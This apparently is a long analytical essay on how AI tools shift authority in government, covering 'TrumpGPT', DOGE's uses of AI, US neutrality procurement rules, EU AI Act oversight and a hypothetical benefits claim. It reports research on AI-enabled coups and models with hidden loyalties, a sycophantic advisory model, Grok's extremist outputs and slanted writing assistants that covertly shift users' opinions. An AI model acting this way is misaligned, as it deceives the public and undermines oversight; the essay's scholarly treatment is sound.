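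Rozenshtein imagines a system he calls "TrumpGPT". The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it predicted his preferences well. Agencies would then run every memo through the model to check that it fit those preferences, and score each recommendation against what the president would probably want. Rozenshtein estimates that a president has time for 20 or perhaps 30 major issues. With such a model, the president could also have an "opinion" on wetland permits and organic labels without ever thinking about them. To keep the model accurate, his staff would occasionally show him a few of its decisions and ask whether he agreed.

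Nobody has shown that such a system exists. Rozenshtein cites as a real precedent the "Fork in the Road" email of January 2025, which offered federal employees a way to resign. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, used Meta's Llama 2 model to review and classify the replies. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could assess loyalty or dissent. It probably could, but sorting replies to a resignation offer is mostly clerical work. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), an advocacy group's list of press reports, goes further and describes the episode as surveillance for disloyalty. It quotes a passage from *Wired* magazine that also mentions surveillance of workers' emails, but in that passage *Wired* attributes only the review and classification of replies to materials it had seen.

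Grant screening is a better precedent. According to the tracker's summary of another Wired report, the US health department spent nearly a year using AI tools from Palantir to flag grants and job descriptions that conflicted with the president's orders on diversity and "gender ideology". In July 2026 a member of Congress asked Vought whether the White House wanted an AI tool to flag grants that did not fit the president's agenda, and Vought did not deny it. This fits Rozenshtein's prediction that a leader's preferences will be used to filter many small decisions. The summaries do not include how often officials overruled the flags, so they cannot show how much influence the tools had.

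In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein and expects presidents to gain more from information coming up to them than from preferences going down. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office that advises the president directly and is connected to specialised systems for areas such as defence, finance and legal analysis. In the bottle example, the prime minister's office could have its own system read all 9,000 replies instead of depending on the ministry's account of them.

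A leader with such a model would have a second channel like the one the Qing emperors built with their confidential reports. But the leader would depend on whoever configured the model, and DiNapoli himself warns that a sycophantic one could create an echo chamber at the top of government. He bases his claim that presidents will inevitably adopt such a model largely on the habits of company executives. He cites research by SAP, which sells business software, in which 44 per cent of senior executives said they would override a decision they had planned because of AI insights. Executives may say this in a survey but act differently when their own bonus is at stake.

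Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take the argument about staff to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Soldiers, police and civil servants can also refuse to cooperate with someone who tries to seize or keep power illegally. If AI systems could do their work, a small group at the top of a government, an army or an AI company could seize or keep power without their help. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it served one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. They propose that developers and governments agree on rules against AI systems helping with a coup, and that more than one group have access to the most capable systems.

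Drafting a briefing is a long way from staging a coup, and the paper is mainly about systems more capable than the ones officials now use for drafting. It is still relevant to small delegations, because officials can check a leader long before anyone calls in the army. They can refuse an instruction, delay it, leak it to a journalist or testify about it afterwards. Suppose that the bottle minister wants to exempt shops below a certain floor area because the limit happens to suit a party donor. If officials prepare the exemption, each of them may work out the reason and object. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of objecting, the chance that at least one does so is

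1 − 0.9ⁿ,

where n is the number of officials involved. With nine officials it is about 61 per cent, and with three it is about 27 per cent. In reality, colleagues influence one another, so the chances are not independent, and one determined expert may matter more than eight nervous juniors. But the minister's risk falls as the team shrinks.

An official who still signs off on decisions remains a possible witness, but she may have little to testify about if she has read only the final summary. The record of instructions to the system could partly replace her testimony if the ministry keeps it and an investigator can obtain it.

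Some people will not regret the loss of this check, because officials who can delay a leader's corrupt plan can also delay a policy that voters chose. Rozenshtein considers and rejects the argument that a president should control everything the executive branch does because only the president and vice-president are elected by the whole country. On that reasoning, a model that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would greatly strengthen democratic accountability. Rozenshtein suggests instead that friction in the bureaucracy may help prevent tyranny.

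The disagreement is partly about whose power is growing. If the bottle minister uses a model to make her officials follow her lawful policy, she gains more effective authority over decisions that were already formally hers. The public may lose a safeguard, but nobody has taken the decision from her. If the prime minister's office or a supplier slants her briefings without telling her, someone else gains power over a decision that the law gave to her. Writers on the control view often discuss the two cases together, although a remedy for the second, such as giving ministers full control of their own system prompts, could make the first worse.

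O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to "come for the federal workforce" sooner or later, whoever is president. The Trump administration has already had to decide who may influence the models that agencies buy, and how far models should help write rules.

### The American rules on neutral models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers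 must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order starts from the worry, shared by holders of the control view, that a private company can put its values into a product that thousands of offices use, and that voters cannot remove the company. Its main example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in the pictures it generated.

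The critics worry about the president. Under the order, incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism counts as DEI. These ideas are contested, but they are also subjects of research, and an official may need a fair summary of that research. An agency that treated any favourable mention of them as a breach would be pushing the model in one direction while calling the result neutral. Trump's explanation at the signing added to that worry: "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

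Vought's memo, issued that December, put the order into practice in milder language. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must include terms on the principles in new contracts for language models, and should add them to existing contracts where practicable, before any extension. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report output that breaks the principles. If a supplier refuses to fix a breach, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the supplier then pays to remove the model.

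Agencies must request only a modest set of information: the acceptable use policy, at least one of the summary cards, user guides and a way to send the supplier feedback, for which a general inbox is enough. An agency may also request "enhanced" information, such as system prompts, bias test results and changes made by resellers, if it thinks its planned use requires it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

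Two gaps in the rules matter more for the control view. The ban on building in ideological judgements applies to developers, and the memo has no comparable ban on agencies adding their own slanted instructions. It even lists customisable system instructions among the features an agency might want to ask about. The rules also exempt national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply them there where practicable. Political leaders have therefore limited what companies may do to the government's models but left themselves fairly free to shape those models.

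Courts are unlikely to do much about either gap under the order, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A shopkeeper who suspected that an American agency's summary was slanted would have to sue under another law. The memo also expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

### Models that draft and rescind rules

In the spring of 2025 DOGE put an undergraduate, Christopher Sweet, in charge of using AI to revise the housing department's regulations. According to the Revolving Door Project's summary of Wired's reporting, he produced a spreadsheet of places where the AI had flagged possible "overreach" by the department. DOGE later introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to *AI in Government*, another essay by Schneier and Sanders, DOGE intended the tool to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules.

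In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the transport department planned to use AI to write rules as well as remove them, using Google's Gemini to draft proposals in minutes instead of months or years. According to notes from an internal meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ. We want good enough." He added that the department was "flooding the zone". Zerzan called it the first agency "fully enabled to use AI to draft rules" and said the president was very excited about the project.

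These were plans and remarks at a meeting, and there is less evidence of what agencies have done since. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, and that agencies are developing other tools to sort public comments. Neither Ascher nor the Revolving Door Project identifies a final rule whose text came from a model. DOGE's target of half the rulebook is therefore much stronger evidence of what its leaders wanted to do with AI than of what AI has enabled them to do.

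The plans fit the control view better than the accumulation view, because people chose the direction in advance. Schneier and Sanders point out that a government could use AI to remove obsolete rules without any ideological aim, much as Ireland did with human staff. But DOGE's supporters wanted deregulation, and the essay argues that they would use the tool to advance that agenda. Whoever writes the instructions for a model that flags "overreach" sets the standard for what counts as overreach.

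The change in scale also weakens the check that officials provide. Specialists in pipeline safety normally have months to argue about a draft and point out that a shortcut may cause an explosion. If the draft arrives in minutes and leaders want many more like it, the specialists have to choose which drafts to read properly. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that agencies should produce no more machine text than their staff can evaluate, and should avoid AI wherever checking an answer takes about as much effort as doing the work. The transport department may be moving the other way. In May 2026 FedScoop reported that the department was considering whether keeping a "human in the loop" was a "limiting factor", and that AI agents might handle tasks such as document requests to trucking firms.

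In the United States, an agency that wants to make or repeal a rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the significant ones and explain its decision. A court can strike the rule down if the reasoning is inadequate. In August 2026 former officials told Bloomberg Law that using AI in rulemaking could lead to legal challenges, because agencies must show "reasoned decision-making" and nobody can fully explain how a language model reaches its output. They were predicting future cases, so it remains unclear how courts will treat a rule that a model helped to write.

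A contract dispute may provide an earlier indication. TRAX International, which lost a $450 million army contract, alleges in the US Court of Federal Claims that the technical evaluation included statements invented by an AI system. One question in the case is whether the official with the authority to choose the winner simply adopted the evaluation board's report. If the court examines this, it will have to consider who actually made the judgement, not just who signed the decision.

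Courts can review only what they can find out. In July 2026 Wired reported that the housing department had withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI. The department's stated reasons included "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input". The withheld documents may include the instructions that would show who had steered the tool, and in which direction.

### How well anyone can steer a model

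Controlling a model may be less useful than this view assumes, because models often fail to do what their owners want. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered some questions with Holocaust denial. Musk released an "improved" version in July, and within days it called itself MechaHitler. The immigration agency ICE used an AI tool to find recruits with police experience, who needed less training. The tool also selected people without it because their CVs contained the word "officer".

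If a president wanted a model to apply his views on organic labelling, he could expect similar surprises, particularly because he may never have formed a view on the subject. Ascher adds that language models are partly random, so the same instruction can produce different answers on different days. Some conservatives even fear that AI will strengthen the bureaucracy against the president, as in the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

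But imprecise control can still be useful to someone with crude aims. At the veterans' department, a DOGE tool marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. It had valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. That is a terrible result for an auditor, but it would serve a leader who mainly wanted a long list of contracts to cancel. Likewise, if an instruction to stress the burden on business works in most summaries but not all, the minister will still read about many more worried shopkeepers than she otherwise would.

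Competition between suppliers gives a government some protection against any one company. USAi, a platform run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much federal purchasing, launched with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. An official who distrusts one model's summary can ask another model, which helps as long as the two do not share the same bias. But switching suppliers may become harder over time. OpenAI and Anthropic charged agencies one dollar for the first year, and Politico noted that such offers could entrench them and disadvantage smaller rivals. Competition also offers little protection against a leader who adds the same instruction to every supplier's product.

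Procurement law has a similar limitation. It helps a government control its suppliers, and the GSA has tried to use it more forcefully. Draft terms reported in April 2026 would require AI suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable, royalty-free licence. Trade groups objected that companies would have to build a separate product for the government, or that agencies would lose access to the most advanced systems. Even if the GSA wins, control will move from companies to the government, where it may be just as concentrated. The newsletter Nonzero describes this as close to a paradox, because AI may become so dangerous that someone has to control it, yet whoever does may gain a dangerous amount of power.

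The president faces fewer legal limits on using AI than his agencies do. DiNapoli points out that most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president does not have to follow. Laws on privacy and presidential records would still apply to a model used in the Oval Office, and Congress could refuse to pay for one unless its prompts, outputs and logs were preserved.

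### What disclosure would reveal

An easier safeguard is to disclose the system prompt and the exact version of the model behind each important document. The executive order gives some support to this idea, since it tells OMB to let suppliers meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. Disclosure could work very well against the simplest kind of deliberate bias. An opposition politician who found "emphasise the burden on small businesses" in the environment ministry's system prompt could understand it without technical training, and an adviser who expected her to find it might not ask for the instruction to be added.

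The housing department's refusal shows the likely objection, that officials need some privacy to think. An official's early question to a chatbot resembles a note in the margin of a draft, which is a fair argument for protecting individual prompts, at least for a time. The argument is much weaker for a system prompt, which applies to everyone's work and is more like a staff manual. A ministry could publish its system prompts, with a dated record of changes, and still keep officials' own questions confidential. Ascher also proposes that anyone inside the agency who reviews a model's output should see the prompts that produced it.

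Disclosing the version is useful mainly because it allows testing. The ministry could keep 50 old consultations that its officials had summarised and run them through the model after every update or change to the instructions. It would need to run each one several times, since a single odd summary might be chance. If complaints about cost moved to the top after a change, someone could ask why. Ascher suggests a similar comparison with past comment records to test a model's accuracy, and the same records could be used to check whether its emphasis had shifted. Comparing versions becomes much harder once a supplier withdraws the old one, unless the ministry has saved enough of its output.

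A system prompt will not reveal a bias that comes from training. Its instructions could be fair while the model still described shopkeepers in the biased way it had learned. Suppliers are unlikely to hand over the model for inspection, and Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding such sensitive technical data where practicable. Comparing the model's summaries with the officials' own would reveal more about this kind of bias than any document the supplier could provide.

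The usefulness of disclosure also depends on who receives it. Under Vought's memo, suppliers give their information to the agency, with no general duty to publish it. This may protect the agency from a supplier, but it wouldn't check the agency's own leaders if they wrote the instructions, because the disclosure would go to them. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and clearance to examine classified systems. He admits that inspectors can fall under the influence of the agencies they oversee. But an inspector could at least compare the instructions with the summaries, which the minister and the officials who sign them may never have the chance to do.

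## The view that delegation to AI is ordinary administration

On the ordinary-administration view, the minister with the bottle scheme is in much the same position as her predecessors, who relied on officials to read thousands of replies for them. If a language model now writes the summary, she can still send it back, and parliament will still blame her if the scheme goes wrong. People who hold this view accept that whoever writes a draft influences the decision, but they think governments have had plenty of practice at managing that influence.

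In Britain the practice goes back at least to the Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper by the Institute for Government think tank, describes that report as in effect the civil service's founding document. The 1854 report called for permanent officials who would "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers, so it treated some influence as part of the job.

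### Clerks, manuals and software

Officials well below ministers have always exercised much of the discretion in government. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. He argued that their routines and shortcuts effectively become public policy, because rules cannot cover every case and staff rarely have time to do everything the rules assume. If a law allows emergency payments for "exceptional hardship", the official handling a claim has to decide, often quickly, what that phrase covers.

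Computers later moved some of this discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the change with Dutch examples, including student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level office, an official meets the citizen and judges the case. In a screen-level office, the official fills in a computer form that limits the possible answers. In a system-level office, software decides almost every case, and the designers and lawyers who turn the statute into code make the important choices. Suppose students who live away from home get a larger grant. A clerk might once have asked a student where she slept during the week, but now a designer has to pick a database entry that counts as living away, and that choice applies to every student in the country.

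Defenders of the ordinary-administration view see AI as the next stage of a shift that states have already absorbed. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, see it as a continuation of what Max Weber called rationalisation, in which offices run on written rules, hierarchy and records so that outsiders can see who decided what. They argue that AI need not blur responsibility, and that if it does, somebody has designed the system or the office badly. They call it an "ethics sink" when responsibility disappears because people attribute it to a machine. Bureaucracies hold people to account through things they care about, such as promotion and staying out of jail. A program has no lasting stake in either, since its operator can delete or rewrite whatever aversions it seems to have.

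They also answer the complaint that nobody fully understands how a language model works inside. They argue that an official does not need to understand this as long as she can check the output against the input. If a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, she can open the documents and look. Managers do not know how a colleague's brain produces a summary either. The Institute for Government makes the same comparison and treats checking a model's work as similar to checking another official's.

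Schmitz and Bryson make the argument conditional on clear lines of human accountability, staff who can verify that the system works, and no use of AI that weakens a bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law or keep government stable. A ministry would have a good claim to be doing ordinary administration if it met these conditions, and a much weaker one if its staff had no time to open the documents.

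Critics can answer that a rule in a manual is easier to contest than a pattern in a model's output. If the ministry's manual included an instruction to log identical letters as one objection, the retailers could obtain the manual and challenge the instruction, in court if necessary. Program code may be hard to get and tedious to read, but it contains the rule it applies. If a language model has learned to mention cost before hygiene, there may be no written rule to challenge, and only testing would reveal the pattern.

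Public bodies are poorly prepared for that kind of testing. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, Tennison (2026) describes how hard it is to evaluate a model's answers even when the model works from authoritative documents, especially if the public body has no collection of good past answers to compare them with. She chairs the panel, a group of outside experts that advises the British government, and says it cannot provide assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. She is mostly concerned with accuracy. Framing is harder to test because there is no correct answer to whether cost or hygiene should come first.

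Defenders can fairly reply that nobody wrote down the clerks' habits either, which was roughly Lipsky's point. But a clerk's habits affect only her own cases. A model's framing can be as hard to identify as those habits and still affect as many cases as a manual does, and governments have little experience with that combination.

Schmitz and Bryson also see some danger in delegation to AI. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials' different moral outlooks correct and complement one another, as when one official questions an instruction that another would have let pass. They also cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who warns that widespread use of AI systems with identical dispositions would endanger this variety. Schmitz and Bryson worry about staff numbers as well, because a government needs enough employees to cope with a crisis and remember how things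 work.

### When variety is bad luck

Variety among officials can simply mean bad luck for the person whose case they decide. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. When an insurance company asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently, the median difference between two underwriters was 55 per cent, about five times what the company's executives had expected. The book also cites a study of American asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent. Few people would defend that difference as a healthy range of moral views.

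This kind of noise is easy to imagine in the bottle consultation. If nine officials sort 1,000 replies each, one may file a shopkeeper's complaint that she has nowhere to keep sticky bottles under cost, while another may file the same complaint under hygiene. A model with a single set of instructions could put all such complaints under one heading. Consistency matters even more for benefits, where two people with the same illness and income should get the same answer.

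But language models do not automatically provide this consistency, because their answers can vary between runs and with the wording of each official's prompt. An agency that wants uniform treatment has to use the same model version and instructions for every case, then test whether similar cases get similar results. The fairness argument therefore supports a purpose-built sorting tool much better than it supports giving every official a chatbot.

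Uniformity also removes one way of noticing a mistake. One asylum judge's admission rate of 5 per cent looks alarming because another judge admitted 88 per cent. If every judge relied on the same overly harsh summary, the admission rates might be close together and all too low, and nobody would see a discrepancy to investigate. An agency could keep some basis for comparison by giving a random sample of cases to officials who work without the tool.

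Kahneman and his colleagues accept that reducing noise can do more harm than good. People may want a hearing from someone who can take their circumstances into account, and a rigid rule can preserve old values after society's values have changed. Their main argument also concerns judgements that should be identical, which many political decisions need not be. The bottle law, for example, leaves the minister free to choose differently from her successor. Uniform sorting of the replies could help her choose, but a uniform recommendation on how to use her discretion would need a different justification.

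### How fast offices change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, give a reason to expect governments to have time to correct such problems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and people to stay in control, with supervising AI becoming a larger part of many jobs. In a follow-up guide in September 2025, they restated the thesis and stressed that a "normal" technology can still be transformative and hard to predict.

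If they are right, the five steps of the accumulation view will take a long time, and each will run into auditors, unions, courts and officials who object. Slow change would give people more chances to notice a loss of authority, though it would not prevent one.

British evaluations give this argument some support. The time savings in the 12-department trial were staff's own estimates. The Department for Business and Trade (2025) was more cautious in evaluating Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for which it had bought 1,000 licences. In observed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it. They produced slides about seven minutes faster but less accurately, and were slower and worse at spreadsheet analysis. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. The trial ran in late 2024, so it is a poor guide to what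 current models can do with a spreadsheet, but it is still useful evidence about whether saving time on tasks changes an office's output.

Access to AI also remains uneven. *Back civil servants to 'rewire Whitehall', report urges*, published by the FDA, a British civil service union, describes a survey of 2,067 civil servants by the union and the Fabian Society, a left-leaning think-tank. Only 29 per cent said that anyone had consulted them about AI at work, and the union's general secretary complained that rollout was inconsistent across departments. Yet 72 per cent had already introduced AI to improve how their team worked, or wanted to do so. When asked about their worries, 56 per cent gave hypothetical examples, and only 3 per cent described something that had gone wrong.

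The Fabian Society takes the last figure as a sign that staff need better communication, since there is little evidence of widespread harm. That is reasonable for errors people notice. But someone who read only a summary that put the shopkeepers' worries on page nine would not notice anything wrong.

The survey also suggests that slow adoption may be a weak safeguard, because hardly anyone involved is trying to keep it slow. Officials want better access to the tools, the union wants protected time for training, and the government wants to "move fast and fix things".

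A chatbot also needs much less reorganisation than an electric motor did. An official can open one on the computer she already has and paste in a report, as the Pentagon's millions of users suggest. According to the Institute for Government, the British government claims that Consult, its tool for grouping consultation responses, works a thousand times faster than human analysts. A ministry could use it for one afternoon a year and still have it sort all 9,000 replies. The slow-adoption argument is therefore stronger against the later steps of the accumulation view, in which ministries lose staff and skills, than against the early steps, in which a model starts to select what officials read.

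Early adoption may even help the minister. The Institute for Government points out that ministers can use a tool such as Redbox to learn about a new subject without waiting for an official briefing. Better-informed ministers should be able to challenge their officials more. The bottle minister could ask a model for the strongest objections to an exemption by floor area and raise them with the team that recommended it. She would have more effective authority over the decision than a predecessor who knew only what officials said.

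The Institute for Government warns that a minister could arrive with superficial talking points from an AI model and become too attached to them, which would make it harder for officials to give good advice. If she uses the same model that drafted the recommendation, it may produce good objections when she asks for them, but it could leave out the same village shops for the same reason. The Institute also warns that when officials use a model to draft advice and nobody asks which political principles its draft puts first, the advice may rest on assumptions that the minister would reject. Officials need to know the subject to notice those assumptions, and junior officials have traditionally learned it partly by gathering evidence for drafts.

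### What the law asks of the person who signs

Defenders of the ordinary-administration view can also point to laws that keep a person responsible. The most detailed is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As a marked-up copy of the amended Act, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out, a person who oversees the system must be in a position to:

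- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it, with a button or something similar.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They require the supplier to make oversight possible, but they don't show that an overworked caseworker ever disagrees with the system. They also don't yet apply to a benefits office, because the amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which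 include assessing claims for essential benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The word "solely" seems to let an office avoid the rule by employing someone to sign whatever the computer recommends.

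In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the rules on automated decisions would not cover the applicant's case, because the bank's decision would not count as automated and SCHUFA's score would not count as a decision. The ruling is good evidence for the ordinary-administration view because the court considered what had determined the outcome, not just who had formally made the decision.

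In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, which it defines by whether the system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The requirements do not apply if the output is only one influence among several.

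Under all three rules, a court, an agency or a supplier asks whether a particular system or output matters enough to count. An official who uses many tools could be influenced slightly by each, even if none matters enough to count on its own.

### Ten exempt tools and one refusal

The AI Act comes close to encouraging this problem. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A supplier can claim the exemption on any of four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, or performs a preparatory task. The July amendments kept all four grounds.

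The European Commission wants suppliers to interpret the exemptions narrowly. A tool that files visa documents in fixed folders may qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not. A tool that finds the relevant law for a benefits official may qualify, but one that recommends what to do with the claim does not. Adding a human check is not enough to qualify, and no system that profiles people can be exempt.

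Suppose Ana, a woman with arthritis, applies for a care allowance. She is eligible only if she needs help on most days, and her doctor's letter is in a language the caseworker can't read. Over several years, the benefits agency has bought ten tools from ten suppliers. Each tool could plausibly qualify for an exemption.

| Tool | Likely ground for exemption | Effect on Ana's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Turns scanned letters into text | Narrow procedural task | None |
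| Translates the doctor's letter | Preparatory task | "Most mornings" becomes "some mornings" |
| Files papers in fixed folders | Narrow procedural task | The physiotherapist's notes go under "correspondence" |
| Marks exact duplicates | Narrow procedural task | None |
| Flags incomplete forms | Narrow procedural task | A missing date delays the claim by three weeks |
| Transcribes the telephone interview | Preparatory task | "I can't do buttons" becomes "I can do buttons" |
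| Links the file to employment records | Preparatory task | It shows her 20 hours of work but not who does the lifting |
| Finds relevant law and guidance | Preparatory task | The note on fluctuating illness is on the second page |
| Polishes the caseworker's draft | Improves completed work | The phrase "on balance" disappears from the refusal |
| Compares finished decisions with past ones | Detects patterns | It flags nothing, because the office has refused similar claims |

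The caseworker reads the translation, the transcript and the employment record, which are consistent. According to them, Ana struggles on some mornings, can do buttons and works half the week. The caseworker refuses the claim, which is the right decision on the papers in front of her. None of the tools evaluated Ana or recommended a refusal. If only the translation had been wrong, the interview would probably have contradicted it and the caseworker might have asked a question, but in this file the two mistakes support each other. The example is hard on the agency, since in a real office some of the mistakes would presumably favour the claimant.

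The European Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. If several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the guidelines treat them as a single system, and the exemptions for the separate parts no longer apply. A supplier that sold all ten tools as one package for assessing benefit claims could not escape the high-risk rules by listing them separately. A tool linked to a high-risk system would keep its exemption only if it was genuinely separable and contributed no material that influenced the outcome of the case. On a strict reading, the translation tool in Ana's case would fail that test.

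But somebody has to apply the test, and in Ana's case nobody is well placed to do so. Each supplier classifies its own product before selling it, based on the product's intended purpose. It must document its reasoning and register the exempt system in an EU database. The translation company does not know about the transcription tool, and neither company intended the two to work together. Their outputs are combined only on the caseworker's screen. The agency knows about all ten, but the guidelines only encourage it to look up the exemptions in the database. Regulators can reclassify a product and fine a supplier that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but these suppliers may all have acted in good faith.

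The guidelines are also a draft and do not bind anyone; only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February.

Ana might have more protection if the agency had used one general chatbot for everything. Under the same draft, if a supplier presents its system as suitable for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. The European Commission adds that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them if the marketing suggests otherwise. The chatbot could therefore count as high-risk, and Article 14 would then apply to it from December 2027.

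The other rules would probably not cover the ten tools. Ana could invoke Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment, but she would have to identify an output on which the caseworker drew strongly, and that judgment concerned a single score. An American claimant would have similar trouble showing that any one of ten outputs was a principal basis for the refusal.

Ana's best protection is an ordinary appeal. A tribunal could ask whether she needs help on most days without knowing that the agency had used AI. A member who had the letter translated again, or asked Ana to do up her coat, might settle the matter in a few minutes. This strongly supports the ordinary-administration view, since appeals deal with the combined effect of everything that went wrong. But appeals help only people who make them, and Ana may not, because she has received a clear and confident letter that agrees with every document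 in her file. The agency could find such cases without waiting for appeals by having caseworkers redo a sample of finished claims without the tools and comparing the results.

The shopkeepers in the bottle consultation have even less to rely on in these laws. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and does not include deciding which shops must take back bottles, so the ministry's tools would not need an exemption. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about individuals, not general rules for shops. The Commission can add uses to the AI Act's list, but only within the eight areas the Act already names, such as policing, migration and essential services. Advice to ministers would fit only if the Commission counted it under the last area, "administration of justice and democratic processes", where the list now covers courts, dispute resolution and attempts to influence elections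 or referendums.

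## How much of an AI system's framing survives human review

Each of the three views depends on how reliably an official notices and corrects slant in an AI system's output before passing it on. If she does this reliably, she gives up little authority by delegating. A legal duty to let her override the system will not help much if she rarely notices the slant.

Suppose the model's summary of the bottle consultation opens with cost and doesn't mention hygiene until page nine. The official who checks it might move hygiene up, or she might fix two clumsy sentences and keep the order, so the framing survives in the text. She might also come away believing that people mainly wrote about cost, and then the framing survives in her opinion too. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly with volunteers recruited online.

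### Writing with a slanted assistant

Maurice Jakesch, an information scientist, asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI assistant whose suggested phrases leaned for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph that took the assistant's side, and more likely to say they held the same opinion (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

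*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this to other subjects in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. Some had help from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which writers could accept with the tab key. One comparison group wrote without help. Another read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without the assistant, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

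Afterwards, everyone rated their opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had used the slanted assistant were nearly half a point closer to its side than people who had written alone. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. Their opinions moved towards the side the researchers had chosen, while the comparison group's did not. Some participants read a warning about the bias before they wrote and others learned of it immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

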